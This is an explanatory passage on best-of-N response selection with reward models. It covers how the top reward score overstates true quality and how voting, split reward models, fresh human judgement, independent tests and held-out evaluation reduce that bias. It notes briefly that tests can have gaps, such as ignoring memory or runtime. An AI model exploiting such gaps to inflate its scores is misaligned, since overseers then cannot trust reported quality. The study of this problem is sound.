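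Voting averages out only the part of the error that changes between attempts. In the example with N = 100, suppose that part accounts for half the error variance. Averaging unlimited attempts would raise the quality of the chosen response from 1.77 to 2.05, but its score would still be too high by 1.02.

Even so, better evaluation can help more than generating more responses. In the same 2025 experiments, using a reasoning model to choose among 8 responses matched or beat using an ordinary reward model to choose among 64, with similar or less computation.

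Researchers could also split the preference data, train a reward model on each half, and use one model to choose the response and the other to estimate its quality. This would remove errors specific to one half of the data, but not biases common to both. A reward model trained on entirely different data would be more independent, but it might be inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts, just as genetic associations can fail to replicate in people of another ancestry.

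Fresh human judgement and checking the answer both come closer to true replication. Wahi argues that reliable improvement depends on evidence of quality that is independent of the score a system is optimizing. This evidence could be the known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. Tests can also have gaps, and Wahi gives the example of a check that covers the visible tests but ignores how much memory or time a program uses. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a standard approach for unfinished solutions, which is to have the language model complete the solution many times and count how often the final answer is correct.

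As an independent check, Hu and Tang tested the original and the latest instructions on 64 tasks they had not used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement and reduced its root mean squared error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error was as large as a typical improvement.

Judging several of the top-scoring responses afresh can also improve the choice. In the example with normal errors, responses with the same score still differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A perfect judge choosing among ten such responses would raise the expected quality by about 1.1, which is large compared with the 1.77 that the reward model achieves with 100 samples.

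If an automatic check is reliable and takes little enough compute to run on every response, the system doesn't need a reward model. A language model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct response in 100 attempts, and a perfect check will find it. With such a check, the probability of failure falls exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that when responses are chosen by normally distributed reward scores, the probability of failure falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of N, even when correct responses dominate the highest scores.
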